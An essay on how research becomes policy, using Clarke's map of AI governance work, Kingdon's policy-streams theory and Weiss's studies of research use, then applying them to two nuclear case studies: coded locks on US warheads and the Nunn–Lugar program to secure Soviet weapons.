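# How Research Becomes Policy, and What Other Fields Can Teach AI Governance

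## The stages between a problem and a policy in force

The research-to-policy pipeline is the series of stages an idea passes through between someone recognizing a problem and a policy on it taking effect. Political scientists have written about such stages since the 1950s. The process can take decades. It involves scientists who notice something wrong, analysts who work out what a government could do about it, campaigners, legislators, and the civil servants or company staff who have to make the policy work, and these people may never meet. Most ideas drop out along the way. AI governance, the effort to shape the laws, norms and institutions that determine what AI does to society, is a young field, and its members have a practical interest in how older fields turned their ideas into policy.

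In January 2022, Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* sorted AI governance work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term effects onto a spectrum from foundational to applied. Clarke guessed that only about 60 people did this work. A reader commented that the process might generalise, so the field could perhaps learn from other communities. The reader doubted that any AI idea had yet moved from one end of the spectrum to the other, wondered whether any idea in climate change or nuclear risk had, and asked for case studies. The doubt was reasonable at the time, because the European Union's AI regulation, which Clarke expected to pass within a few years, was still a draft.

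### Five kinds of work

*Strategy research* is at the foundational end of Clarke's spectrum. It starts from uncertainty about how AI will develop and where the danger lies, and when it goes well, it ends with a high-level goal. One example is forecasting when "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, will arrive. If that date is close, slowly building a large field of experts looks like a poor plan. In 2022, the people doing this work were at university institutes such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, the funder Open Philanthropy and a few think tanks. Their questions could be narrow. For example, someone might study how much computation the human brain performs only because the answer affects the forecast.

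*Tactics research* looks for a plan to reach a goal that someone has already chosen. Much the same organizations did this work. Clarke's examples include *Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims*, which proposes practices that would let AI developers make statements about their work that others could hold them to. The goals were better oversight and less pressure on companies to cut corners to get ahead.

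*Policy development* turns a plan into a proposal that a decision-maker could adopt, by settling the precise request and its wording and fitting both to the institution that will receive them. One example is a white paper on how governments might monitor AI development. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology did a good deal of this work alongside its research. *Advocacy* takes the finished proposal to the people with authority over it, and the advocate has to judge who should make the request, to whom and when. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this when its *Future Proof* report called for a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. *Implementation* is the last stage, in which civil servants or companies carry out the policy and somebody's behavior changes. Clarke wrote that people go into these three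 kinds of work partly because they think the details of a policy are often critical to its success, since a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless.

A policy in force need not be a law. Clarke also counts company policies, such as norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. The applied stages require less solitary thinking and more meetings to learn who has authority over a question and what the other people involved want.

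Clarke's spectrum is a simplification, not a timetable, and plenty of work fits no single class. The Georgetown center mostly did tactics, policy development and advocacy, but its map of the semiconductor supply chain counts as strategy research. Later stages can also inform earlier ones. An advocate who learns in a meeting that a proposal is politically hopeless has learned something that should change the proposal, and perhaps the research behind it.

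Another reason not to read the spectrum from left to right is a blockage at the very start, which Luke Muehlhauser described in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants and had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, including whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe, and Muehlhauser suspected that agreement had shrunk over the preceding few years. Waiting for a settled strategy would therefore have delayed policy for a long time. Clarke thought policy did not have to wait. Tactics research builds expertise and connections even before anyone has settled the goal, and policy work could concentrate on general measures that would help with a broad class of problems, plus the occasional specific one that was obviously good.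 Clarke also pointed out that this approach carries some risk of locking in a measure that later turns out to be harmful.

### Kingdon's three streams

In 1956 the political scientist Harold Lasswell divided policymaking into seven stages, from gathering intelligence to terminating a policy, according to Landry Signé's review for the Brookings Institution, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026). In the idealized version, officials define a problem, neutral experts draw up the options, officials pick the best one, and implementation and evaluation follow. Paul Cairney, in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018), calls this account "the biggest work of fiction in policy studies".

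Its main rival comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied the US federal government for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model, which Cohen, March and Olsen proposed in a 1972 article. They argued that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing often exist independently inside an organization and combine in ways nobody planned. Kingdon's version has three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticize and revise proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, interest-group campaigns and swings in the national mood.

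The three mostly run separately. A *policy window* is a short period when they can meet, because officials are paying attention, a workable proposal exists and there is some political motive to adopt it. A *policy entrepreneur* is a person who invests time, energy and resources in joining a favored solution to a problem while the window lasts. Cairney compares the window to a space launch, which controllers will abort unless every relevant condition is right, and engineers can influence some of those conditions but not others, such as the weather.

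If this picture is right, solutions should often be older than the problems they solve. Officials' attention shifts from issue to issue within months, while a proposal for major change may need years or decades of redrafting before enough specialists accept it, a process Kingdon called "softening up". When a window opens, he wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch." So advocates keep their proposals ready and wait for a problem to attach them to. One American example is prepaid group practice, in which members pay a fixed sum in advance and a group of doctors provides their care. The model has its roots in the 1930s (Luft and Greenlick, 1996, *The Contribution of Group and Staff Model HMOs to American Medicine*). About forty years later, in 1973, when medical costs had become a national worry, Congress passed a law to promote such plans under the new name of health maintenance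 organizations.

In Kingdon's account, the attention a problem gets also does not depend on the strength of the evidence. Cairney's example is tobacco, often cited as the model case of science driving policy. Rigorous studies of the harm mattered, but campaigners also put a monetary cost on smoking, talked about children, set a right to clean air against the right to smoke, and described smoking as an epidemic. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more research can reduce, from ambiguity, which exists when people can reasonably understand a problem in more than one way. More data will not settle whether the health department or the trade department should be responsible for tobacco. One side has to win that argument first, and officials may well ask for the data afterward.

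The two accounts also differ on timing. The stage model, read as a schedule, implies fairly steady progress, with each stage setting off the next. On Kingdon's account, a proposal can make no visible progress for twenty years and then pass in a few months, so anyone assessing it in year nineteen would judge it a failure.

It is unclear how well this theory predicts policy. Kingdon set out to explain how issues get onto the agenda, and many issues that get there go no further. Later scholars have therefore split the window in two. In the version that Signé credits to Herweg and colleagues, an "agenda window" produces a proposal, and a separate "decision window" determines whether it passes. Vetoes and party numbers matter much more in the decision window. Sudden events open windows less reliably than the popular version of the theory suggests. Birkland found in 1998 that whether a focusing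 event, such as a disaster or an accident, opens a window depends partly on whether organized groups are already there to use it. In Canada, according to a quantitative study that Cairney cites, windows opened most often because of the election calendar, which anyone can plan around. Kingdon likened entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave, but in a city government or a school system one determined person can sometimes influence all three streams.

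A bigger worry is that the vocabulary is loose. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's framework. Only 334, about one in ten, had abstracts that described applying or testing it. They also quote an earlier review's complaint that scholars use the same words without sharing definitions. It is easy to look back at almost any success and find a problem, a solution and a political moment that coincided. The claim that the streams "met" therefore explains little without cases where two were present, the third was missing, and nothing happened.

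Clarke's and Kingdon's accounts are more compatible than they seem. Clarke's stages are tasks that somebody has to do. Kingdon describes the order and timing of those tasks, and suggests that separate groups do them in parallel, sometimes for unrelated reasons. An idea has completed the process if every task was done and a policy resulted, even if the plan came before the goal.

### Influence without a decision

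Both accounts still assume that at some point somebody picks up an idea and adopts it. Carol Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) gave reasons to doubt that research usually reaches government this way. Weiss and two colleagues had interviewed 155 senior staff at federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States, asking whether and how they consciously used social science research in their work.

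Only 7% described a specific use of research. Half described a general use, such as keeping up with the field or setting a direction. Another 10% said they used research but could not say how, 22% said they did not use it consciously, and 11% said they never used it. Weiss admitted that the interviewers had pushed for specifics to the point of "verging on nagging". The most concrete answer came from a federal official whose institute had shifted its emphasis to outpatient services because it had data indicating that they could treat most alcoholics.

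Weiss took the vague answers seriously. On this reading, research gradually becomes part of the background knowledge officials use to make sense of a situation, and they forget where it came from, much as scientists forget the sources of their own ideas. Decisions can be equally hard to trace. In a large organization, many offices take small, uncoordinated steps until a policy exists that nobody deliberately chose, a process Weiss called accretion. A policy made this way has no single moment at which anyone could have consulted a study. In an earlier article, quoted by Carrie Conaway, Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

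These are self-reports from a single field in the 1970s, and it is easy for an interviewee to give a warm but vague yes. Weiss was suspicious too, but was persuaded by the detailed descriptions. That seems fair for the people who could at least describe a general use, but less so for the 22% who only had a sense that their reading had influenced them.

Weiss had also explained why policymakers rarely use research directly. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a 1979 article, a study that officials commission to settle a decision can do so only if many conditions are met at once. The decision must be well defined, identifiable people must be responsible for it, and the issue must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, fit the circumstances, arrive while the officials are still considering the question, and not conflict with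 any strong political interest. Research can influence policy slowly without meeting these conditions, but wrong or merely fashionable generalizations spread the same way.

Evidence can also take years to change policy. *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on a lecture by Weiss, describes DARE, a program in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Between 60% and 80% of school districts ran it. Randomized evaluations found that its pupils were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but the districts kept running it. Some told the researchers that they had never expected an hour a week to change a teenager's behavior five years later, and that they valued children getting to know a police officer. About eight years after the first negative results, many of the districts in Weiss's study had cut the program back or dropped it. Weiss thought the evidence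 had finally persuaded them, but teenage drug use had also stopped being a crisis by then, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence mattered.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence about how ideas become policy support different conclusions. The history of a single idea, from the first notice of the problem to the policy in force, can show that an idea can become policy and how each step happened. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the research or the campaign, and scholars still dispute whether science drove even the ozone treaty. Failed attempts are a check on such histories, because anyone who studies only successes can easily mistake whatever they have in common for the cause. A failure can show that good research or a ready proposal was not enough, though a stalled idea may still succeed when a political opportunity arises.

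Counts can measure how common something is, which no single story can, but they depend heavily on how "use" is defined. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes the word as elusive, with a meaning that shifts between institutions. Weiss's 155 interviews give a rate of use of 7% if only specific uses count, 57% if general uses also count, and 67% if a bare yes is enough.

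Experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher decides at random who sees what. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) reports on conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a hypothetical choice at once, to find out which qualities of evidence sway American local officials when they recommend whether to expand a policy. The results are good evidence of what officials prefer on a questionnaire, but weaker evidence of what a city council does two years later. Applying any of these findings to AI requires analogy, which works only where AI shares the feature that produced the result in the older case.

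## Nuclear weapons: locks on warheads and the securing of the Soviet arsenal

Two American nuclear policies began as an analyst's worry and became working programs. The first put coded locks on warheads, so that a person holding a weapon could not set it off without a code that someone else kept. The second paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart. Declassified documents and participants' accounts cover most of the steps in both, although many participants were describing, years later, a success they had helped bring about.

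### Who holds the bomb

When the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed in the late 1940s, the United States still had to decide who at home should hold its bombs, and it first chose civilians. Officials defended civilian custody rigidly for a few years, then relaxed it "with surprising speed" once the military wanted weapons ready for use and the Soviet threat grew (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*). By the end of the 1950s there were American nuclear weapons in several European countries, some on aircraft and missiles that allied crews would fly or fire.

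American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957, according to an analyst who studied the problem at RAND, then an Air Force think tank. In a recollection included in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, the analyst wrote that sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon and could have detonated it alone without authorization.

Fred Iklé's RAND memorandum RM-2251, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing unless its surroundings match those of an authorized launch. For example, as Steven Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000*, a bomb on a missile should undergo high acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration and heat, so a safety mechanism can wait for that sequence before letting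 the bomb arm.

Sensors protect well against accidents, such as a bomb falling from an aircraft, but less well against a person trying to set the bomb off. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who had studied the locks at length, thought that somebody with the bomb in hand could presumably fake the signals, because they come from outside its tamper-resistant shell. A lock that needs a secret number does not have this weakness, because having the weapon does not give anyone the number.

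Historians of nuclear safety regard Iklé's memorandum as a key document, but others were also working on weapon safety. The government already had a safety board for atomic weapons in 1957, the Air Force had a group studying the safety of its nuclear systems by 1958, and environmental sensing devices for warheads appeared that same year. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later hardware depended on the memorandum.

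### From a German runway to the president

Late in 1960, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory toured American storage sites in Western Europe with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Agnew recalled years later seeing German fighter-bombers at one airbase carrying American nuclear weapons, which the German pilots virtually controlled. Agnew asked the young American soldier on guard what he would do if the pilots came running out to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the weapons.

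The committee was alarmed by missiles as well as aircraft. In a closed session on February 20, 1961, members discussed the Jupiter missiles that the United States had put in Italy and Turkey. Under the rules, no one person could fire a missile, because an American officer held one of the keys. Congressman Chet Holifield thought this was a charade. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) quotes him as saying the Italians need only hit the American officer "with a blackjack and they have got his key."

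Agnew thought a coded switch in the arming circuits would solve much of this, because possessing a weapon would no longer be enough to use it. Iklé's memorandum had no device to accompany it, but Agnew took an early version to Washington for a closed hearing of the committee. Two custodians would run a cable from a decoder to the weapon and dial in a four-digit code that neither knew in full. In the spring of 1961 Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the hardware around the nuclear explosive, showed Congress a prototype of an electromechanical lock. According to a popular but poorly documented story, the device was first called the "proscribed action link" and became the permissive action link, or PAL, because the military disliked a word that means forbidden.

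Committee members also questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of a National Security Archive briefing. An administration task force under General Earle Partridge found the safeguards on weapons in American hands adequate, but it recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allies and noted that permissive links would help. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not really focused on weapons security and that the Defense Department should look further, OpEdNews reports.

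Kennedy asked Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, what it would take to put locks on nuclear weapons in NATO. Wiesner's answer of May 29, 1962, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), began with the purposes a lock might serve. It might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the law on American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Each aim was technically harder than the one before. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first at least in part. He thought the last would need a weapon that destroyed itself if somebody tampered with the lock, and nobody had yet developed such a weapon.

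Wiesner left open which aim was right and worked out how quickly the best existing equipment could go into weapons already in Europe. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs that were hard to refit would get a mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket as a stopgap. The plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells would go into safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a very small weapon meant for use near the front, got nothing because it was too difficult to equip. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, estimated costs and completion dates for five versions of the program.

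| Option | Weapons to be locked | Total cost | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs on allied aircraft held at quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
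| IV | Option III, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except on American systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

On June 6, eight days later, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 and chose the fifth option. The third option would have covered every weapon an ally might take, and so would have answered Holifield's concern. Kennedy also locked the weapons held by American troops, which suggests he shared Wiesner's third aim of keeping American units from firing on their own initiative. The widest option cost about $20 million more than the cheapest, and Wiesner had told him that at this price he could decide on policy grounds alone.

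Wiesner did not mention Iklé. Wiesner's list opens with the lone deranged individual, one of the dangers RAND had studied, but by then the locks were needed least for that purpose. The danger that drove the decision in 1962 was that an allied government or squadron might take control of the weapons. Iklé's idea reached the president because other people had found this second reason to want the locks.

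### Fifteen more years to the Minuteman

In March 1963 a National Security Council memorandum, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), gave the program top priority for resources. The locks spread more slowly beyond Europe. A government paper from August 1963 was titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman", after the intercontinental missile that the Air Force was then placing in silos. In July 1964 the deputy secretary of defense wrote to the White House about a "modified installation" of the locks on various weapons. The Minuteman did not get an effective coded barrier until 1977.

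The armed forces had a serious reason to resist the locks. Wiesner acknowledged that a locked weapon would not work if the number failed to arrive from headquarters, and Bellovin notes that the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent the use of nuclear weapons in a war. A missile that failed to fire on a valid order would undermine deterrence, and communications would be among the first things lost in a nuclear war. Wiesner replied that the number could be held at any level of command. If necessary, the president could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been without the lock. This made the policy easier to accept, but it also meant that the lock's protection depended on where the number was kept.

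The military saw an advantage in the locks in one place, West Germany. Bellovin writes that the border there was indefensible against a massive armored attack, so the plan relied on small nuclear weapons close to the front, where Soviet troops might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might use one. Locks addressed both problems and let the army keep the weapons near the front. For missiles in silos in the American interior, locks offered the Air Force no comparable benefit to justify the risk that a missile would not launch.

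People have long disputed whether the Minuteman's launch code was a row of zeros. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Air Force had set the code to 00000000 from 1962 to 1977, and that launch crews knew it. He described asking Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, what McNamara had believed in the 1960s about the technical locks on these missiles.

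When the claim drew wide press coverage in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon flatly denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the Air Force's own manuals. Before a missile would accept a launch command, the crew had to "enable" it from a panel with eight number wheels. The manual in force in June 1973 gave the normal setting of the wheels as 00000000. The wartime checklist had a step for turning the switch beside the wheels but none for entering a code. The March 1978 manual had a new step for inserting an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair found no earlier reference to unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

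Blair's best evidence is the official history for 1977 written by the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles. It records that SAC had to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code, which from then on would arrive only with an authenticated order to fire. The launch centers must therefore have held the code before then.

Blair has much the stronger argument on the substance. The Air Force's denial may be defensible as a narrow claim about the word "code", since one might say that there was no eight-zero code if the zeros were simply the resting position of the wheels. But that would make the underlying problem worse, because the crew would have needed nothing from outside to enable a missile. Blair also complained that the document the Air Force sent to Congress showed the later panel and left out the 1977 change.

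The zeros do not prove that the Air Force defied Kennedy's directive. Bellovin, who wrote that Blair was very well respected but that the 2004 article puzzled him, pointed out that it confuses two devices. A permissive action link is part of the warhead, inside its protective shell. The Minuteman panel belonged to what Bellovin calls a use control system, which governs the launch vehicle. Kennedy's 1962 order covered only weapons assigned to NATO commands. In Bellovin's view, the link was never meant to restrain American launch officers, because Kennedy could not have persuaded Congress to accept a device aimed at America's own commanders. The principle behind the lock is that the people beside a weapon should not be able to use it unaided. The zeros show that this principle had not reached the largest part of the land-based missile force fifteen years after a president had accepted it for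 Europe.

Why it arrived in 1977 is also in some dispute. Bellovin connected it with an article that Blair published that year on the danger of somebody seizing a silo, and thought officials had reacted swiftly to the article. According to SAC's own history, as Blair quotes it, this central nuclear safeguard was introduced to make up for a staffing cut. To save money, SAC wanted fewer launch crews working more frequent shifts, and under a program called Rivet Save it proposed to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. Its rule that two people must always watch each other would then lapse for hours at a time, so it needed a technical substitute. Both explanations may be partly right, but the documentary evidence supports the second.

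By December 1975, Iklé was director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. At a National Security Council meeting that month, he objected that launching missiles on warning of an attack would be "accident prone" and "dangerous". Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, suggested that command arrangements could prevent any launch without "presidential authority", according to the National Security Archive. If Blair is right, the crews in the launch centers had everything they needed to fire at the time.

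### What Carnegie paid for

The Soviet Union had its own custody problem, and American directives did not apply there. Preparations to address it began well before anyone expected the country to collapse.

In 1978 David Hamburg, a professor of psychiatry, helped organize a meeting of American, Soviet and West European scholars on preventing crises. He became president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large grant-making foundation, in 1982. The next year Carnegie started a program called Avoiding Nuclear War. Carnegie described its aims as reviving the academic study of international security, strengthening American institutions in the field, and supporting direct links between American and Soviet experts (collected in Soskis 2013, *Nunn-Lugar Report*).

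The links were routine. Hamburg recalled a joint group on crisis prevention that met formally twice a year, once in each country, while younger scholars traveled back and forth between meetings to prepare. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, Carnegie and two other foundations, MacArthur and W. Alton Jones, supported a group of American and Soviet scientists that developed arms control options for him. In Washington, the foundations paid for dinners where researchers met officials and week-long seminars where members of Congress met scholars. Between the end of 1984 and the end of 1989, MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a think tank, the last worth $5 million over five years.

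The research that came out of this shared the idea that each superpower would be safer if both were open about how they guarded their weapons and helped each other reduce them. Proponents called this idea cooperative security. Ashton Carter at Harvard, William Perry at Stanford and John Steinbruner at Brookings developed it together.

None of them had predicted what happened in 1991. After a meeting with Gorbachev in 1988, Hamburg told him that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century, then asked Senator Sam Nunn whether he had got carried away. Nunn thought the direction was right and the timescale perhaps a little optimistic. Carnegie had funded people who knew the subject and one another, which turned out to be useful for a problem its program had not been designed around. Soskis could not establish how much of the field would have existed without the money, and he noted that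 most accounts mention the decade of grants without examining it.

### Nunn–Aspin fails and Nunn–Lugar passes

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed within days. Shortly afterward Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, accepted an invitation to Moscow. He came home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviet leadership keep control of its roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons. Several thousand of them were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which would briefly have the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world after becoming independent.

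Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House of Representatives, had acted faster, proposing $1 billion in humanitarian aid a week after the coup attempt. The two men merged their plans and tried to add them to the annual defense bill. The merged plan covered humanitarian aid; help with transporting, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons; converting arms factories to civilian work; environmental cleanup of military sites; and training and housing for officers leaving the Soviet missile forces.

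The United States was in a recession, polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, and the White House gave the plan little support. Some senators told Nunn that they could not defend it in a one-minute sound bite. Around November 13, Nunn and Aspin withdrew it.

Carter's group at Harvard had meanwhile finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons could break down. The researchers argued that the system was already weak and that revolution, the secession of republics or general disorder could let warheads, bomb material or expertise fall into dangerous hands. They recommended an American assistance program. Carter later said, "We had the study but not yet the audience."

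On November 19, six days after the withdrawal, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner together with Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had offered to help. Carter presented the study, then stayed after the meeting with three of the senators' aides to start drafting a bill. On November 21 Nunn and Lugar had sixteen senators to breakfast, where Carter repeated his briefing. The next day Nunn and Lugar published a column in the *Washington Post*.

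The Senate passed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act by 86 to 8 on November 25, with $500 million in funding. Carter and Perry's memoir dates the vote to November 28, but that was Thanksgiving Day. The final figure was $400 million when President George H. W. Bush signed the law on December 12. In *The Nunn-Lugar Initiative*, Senators Nunn and Lugar explain that the Pentagon could transfer the money from its existing accounts, so no one had to vote for new spending.

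### Did the study change the outcome?

Nunn and Lugar called this the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever experienced, and several writers have used Nunn–Aspin as a rough control for measuring the study's influence. The comparison is unusually close for a historical event, because the same chairman put similar proposals to the same Congress within two weeks. The first failed, and the second succeeded after Carter gave his briefing.

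The two bills are still not similar enough to isolate the effect of the study. The second had a Republican sponsor and was narrower. It emphasized weapons and dropped most of the aid to officers and factories, so that a senator could describe it at home as spending on American defense. In Lugar's account, the two senators had already agreed to try for a narrow nuclear plan before Congress left for the year, and the experts became involved after that. Carter and Perry say that the senators' aides were "working on a similar scheme" when they met. Nunn then swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining at the breakfast, and the memoir concedes that the support in the room was "not all of it motivated strictly by the problem at hand."

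The size of the reversal is also hard to measure. The sponsors of Nunn–Aspin had withdrawn it, so there is no earlier tally to compare with the 86 to 8 vote, although Soskis writes of senators who had voted against it and then changed their votes. If all sixteen senators at the breakfast had voted no, the later bill would still have passed by 70 to 24. This calculation can't settle how much the briefing mattered, since senators take cues from colleagues they trust and the bill had 24 cosponsors. But it suggests that the briefing mattered more for getting the bill to the floor in the last days of the session than for winning the vote.

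Sara Kutchesfahani, whose 2010 doctoral dissertation is one of Soskis's main sources, puts more weight on Soviet visitors. Between late October and November 15, four of them came to Washington to ask for help. Aleksandr Yakovlev was a senior adviser to Gorbachev, Sergey Rogov and Andrey Kokoshin were defense analysts at a Moscow institute, and Viktor Mikhailov was the deputy minister for atomic energy. Around October 24, Mikhailov told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons safely, and asked, "Can you help?" One American arms control expert told Kutchesfahani that none of it would have happened without the Russians, and Lugar said something similar in a 1999 article.

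A request from the owner of the weapons is a different kind of evidence from a Harvard study, and it answers the objection that the Soviets would never let Americans near their arsenal. Still, it is hard to treat the visits as the decisive difference, because most of them took place before Nunn and Aspin gave up. If the visitors' warnings were enough, they should have helped the first proposal too. The warnings may have taken time to persuade people, or may have mattered mainly for Lugar, who was not yet a sponsor. Kutchesfahani also credits the visitors with shifting the argument from humanitarian aid to national security. Soskis is unconvinced, because the security argument was already common in the American research.

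The study's effect is also hard to separate out because Nunn and Lugar may already have belonged to the network that produced it. Hamburg remembered a steering committee on preventing proliferation that had met regularly, with five members: himself, Perry, Steinbruner, Nunn and Lugar. If he remembered correctly, the November 19 briefing is less likely to have changed the senators' minds, but Carnegie's long investment becomes more important. A former member of Carter's project, later a senior official, told Kutchesfahani that Congress might have had nothing to put into its bill without the early findings, that the researchers could never have made law without the senators, and that the two groups might never have connected without their earlier relationships.

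Soskis is cautious about what would have happened without the study. Nunn cared about the problem and had knowledgeable staff, so he might have got a similar bill through by himself, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast." The Soviet Union was weeks from dissolution, so a delay might have left nuclear material unsecured. This judgment seems about right, and the claim that the study sped up the law is better supported than the claim that the law depended on it. Even so, most of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the matter. The senators had reason to say that an argument had persuaded their colleagues, Carter and Perry had made that argument, and Carnegie had funded the study.

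### Spending the money

In July 1992, more than seven months after the vote, *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that a lack of funds had not been a problem, but that officials had yet to tie most of the $400 million to specific projects. American negotiators had reached agreements to protect weapons in transit, help Russia respond to accidents, and provide containers for nuclear material. None of these was directly linked to faster dismantling. Russian officials wanted help with a large storage facility for uranium and plutonium from old warheads, and GAO thought the request raised many questions, including how to ensure that nobody reused the material in weapons.

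The emergency had justified passing a law in twelve days, but spending the money took longer. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable. American officials had to persuade a former enemy to open some of its most secret sites, and the National Security Archive describes "fierce resistance" from old-school officials inside the Russian ministries. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had to agree separately.

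The law did not stay narrow either. In March 1992 Nunn, Lugar and two other senators toured Russia and Ukraine with Carter, Perry and Hamburg, at Carnegie's expense. When they returned, they got Congress to add defense conversion, environmental cleanup and housing for missile officers to the following year's program. All three had been in the proposal that Nunn and Aspin withdrew. Much of that first plan therefore became law, helped by the earlier passage of the nuclear part and by the senators' reports of what they had seen.

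The researchers then worked to put their research into practice. Perry became secretary of defense, and Carter became an assistant secretary responsible for the program. Laura Holgate, who had been on the Harvard team, joined the Defense Department in 1993 to work on it. In 1994 a joint operation moved about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to the United States. By the end of the decade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited.

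Critics thought the program had drifted in the meantime. *The Nunn-Lugar Act*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank skeptical of government spending, argued that a response to a real emergency had become a Pentagon bureaucracy and had done relatively little to destroy weapons. That was a fair complaint about the early years, but later results did not bear it out. By Lugar's count in December 2009, the program had eliminated or dismantled 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 498 missile sites, 155 bombers, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 32 submarines and 960 metric tons of chemical weapons.

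These large numbers include work that would have been done without the program. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty to cut their long-range forces in July 1991, before the coup, and Russia would have scrapped some of these weapons anyway as they aged. American money most plausibly made a difference in the speed and safety of the work, at a time when the Russian state could not pay its own scientists, and in the three republics that might have kept their arsenals. A tally of missiles does not capture those effects. The program's own histories give little attention to how much of the work depended on it. Joseph Harahan's *With Courage and Persistence*, from the Defense Department agency that ran the program, was written to celebrate the officials who made it succeed.

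Russia withdrew in 2012, saying it no longer needed foreign aid. Some cooperation continued with little publicity, and in February 2013 the United States and Russia jointly removed enriched uranium from the Czech Republic. The American program continued elsewhere and now works with dozens of countries in Africa and Asia on infectious disease as well as weapons.

### Comparing the two

The locks took three years and eight months to get from Iklé's memorandum to Kennedy's signature in June 1962, and the same principle took about fifteen more years to reach the Minuteman missiles in their silos. The Nunn–Lugar law came less than four months after the coup, following eight years of grants, but most of the money then sat unused for the better part of a year. In both cases, the date of adoption is a poor guide to when anything changed.

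The research helped in different ways because different people had to agree. Kennedy could order the locks himself and needed Congress only for a modest sum. A memo helped him by reducing a vague worry to five options with their costs, and by then Iklé's general case for locks was in the background. In 1991 the White House stood aside, so Nunn needed a majority of senators, many of whom faced voters who disliked foreign aid. The details of the Harvard study may have mattered less to these senators than its subject, which let them talk about loose warheads instead of charity.

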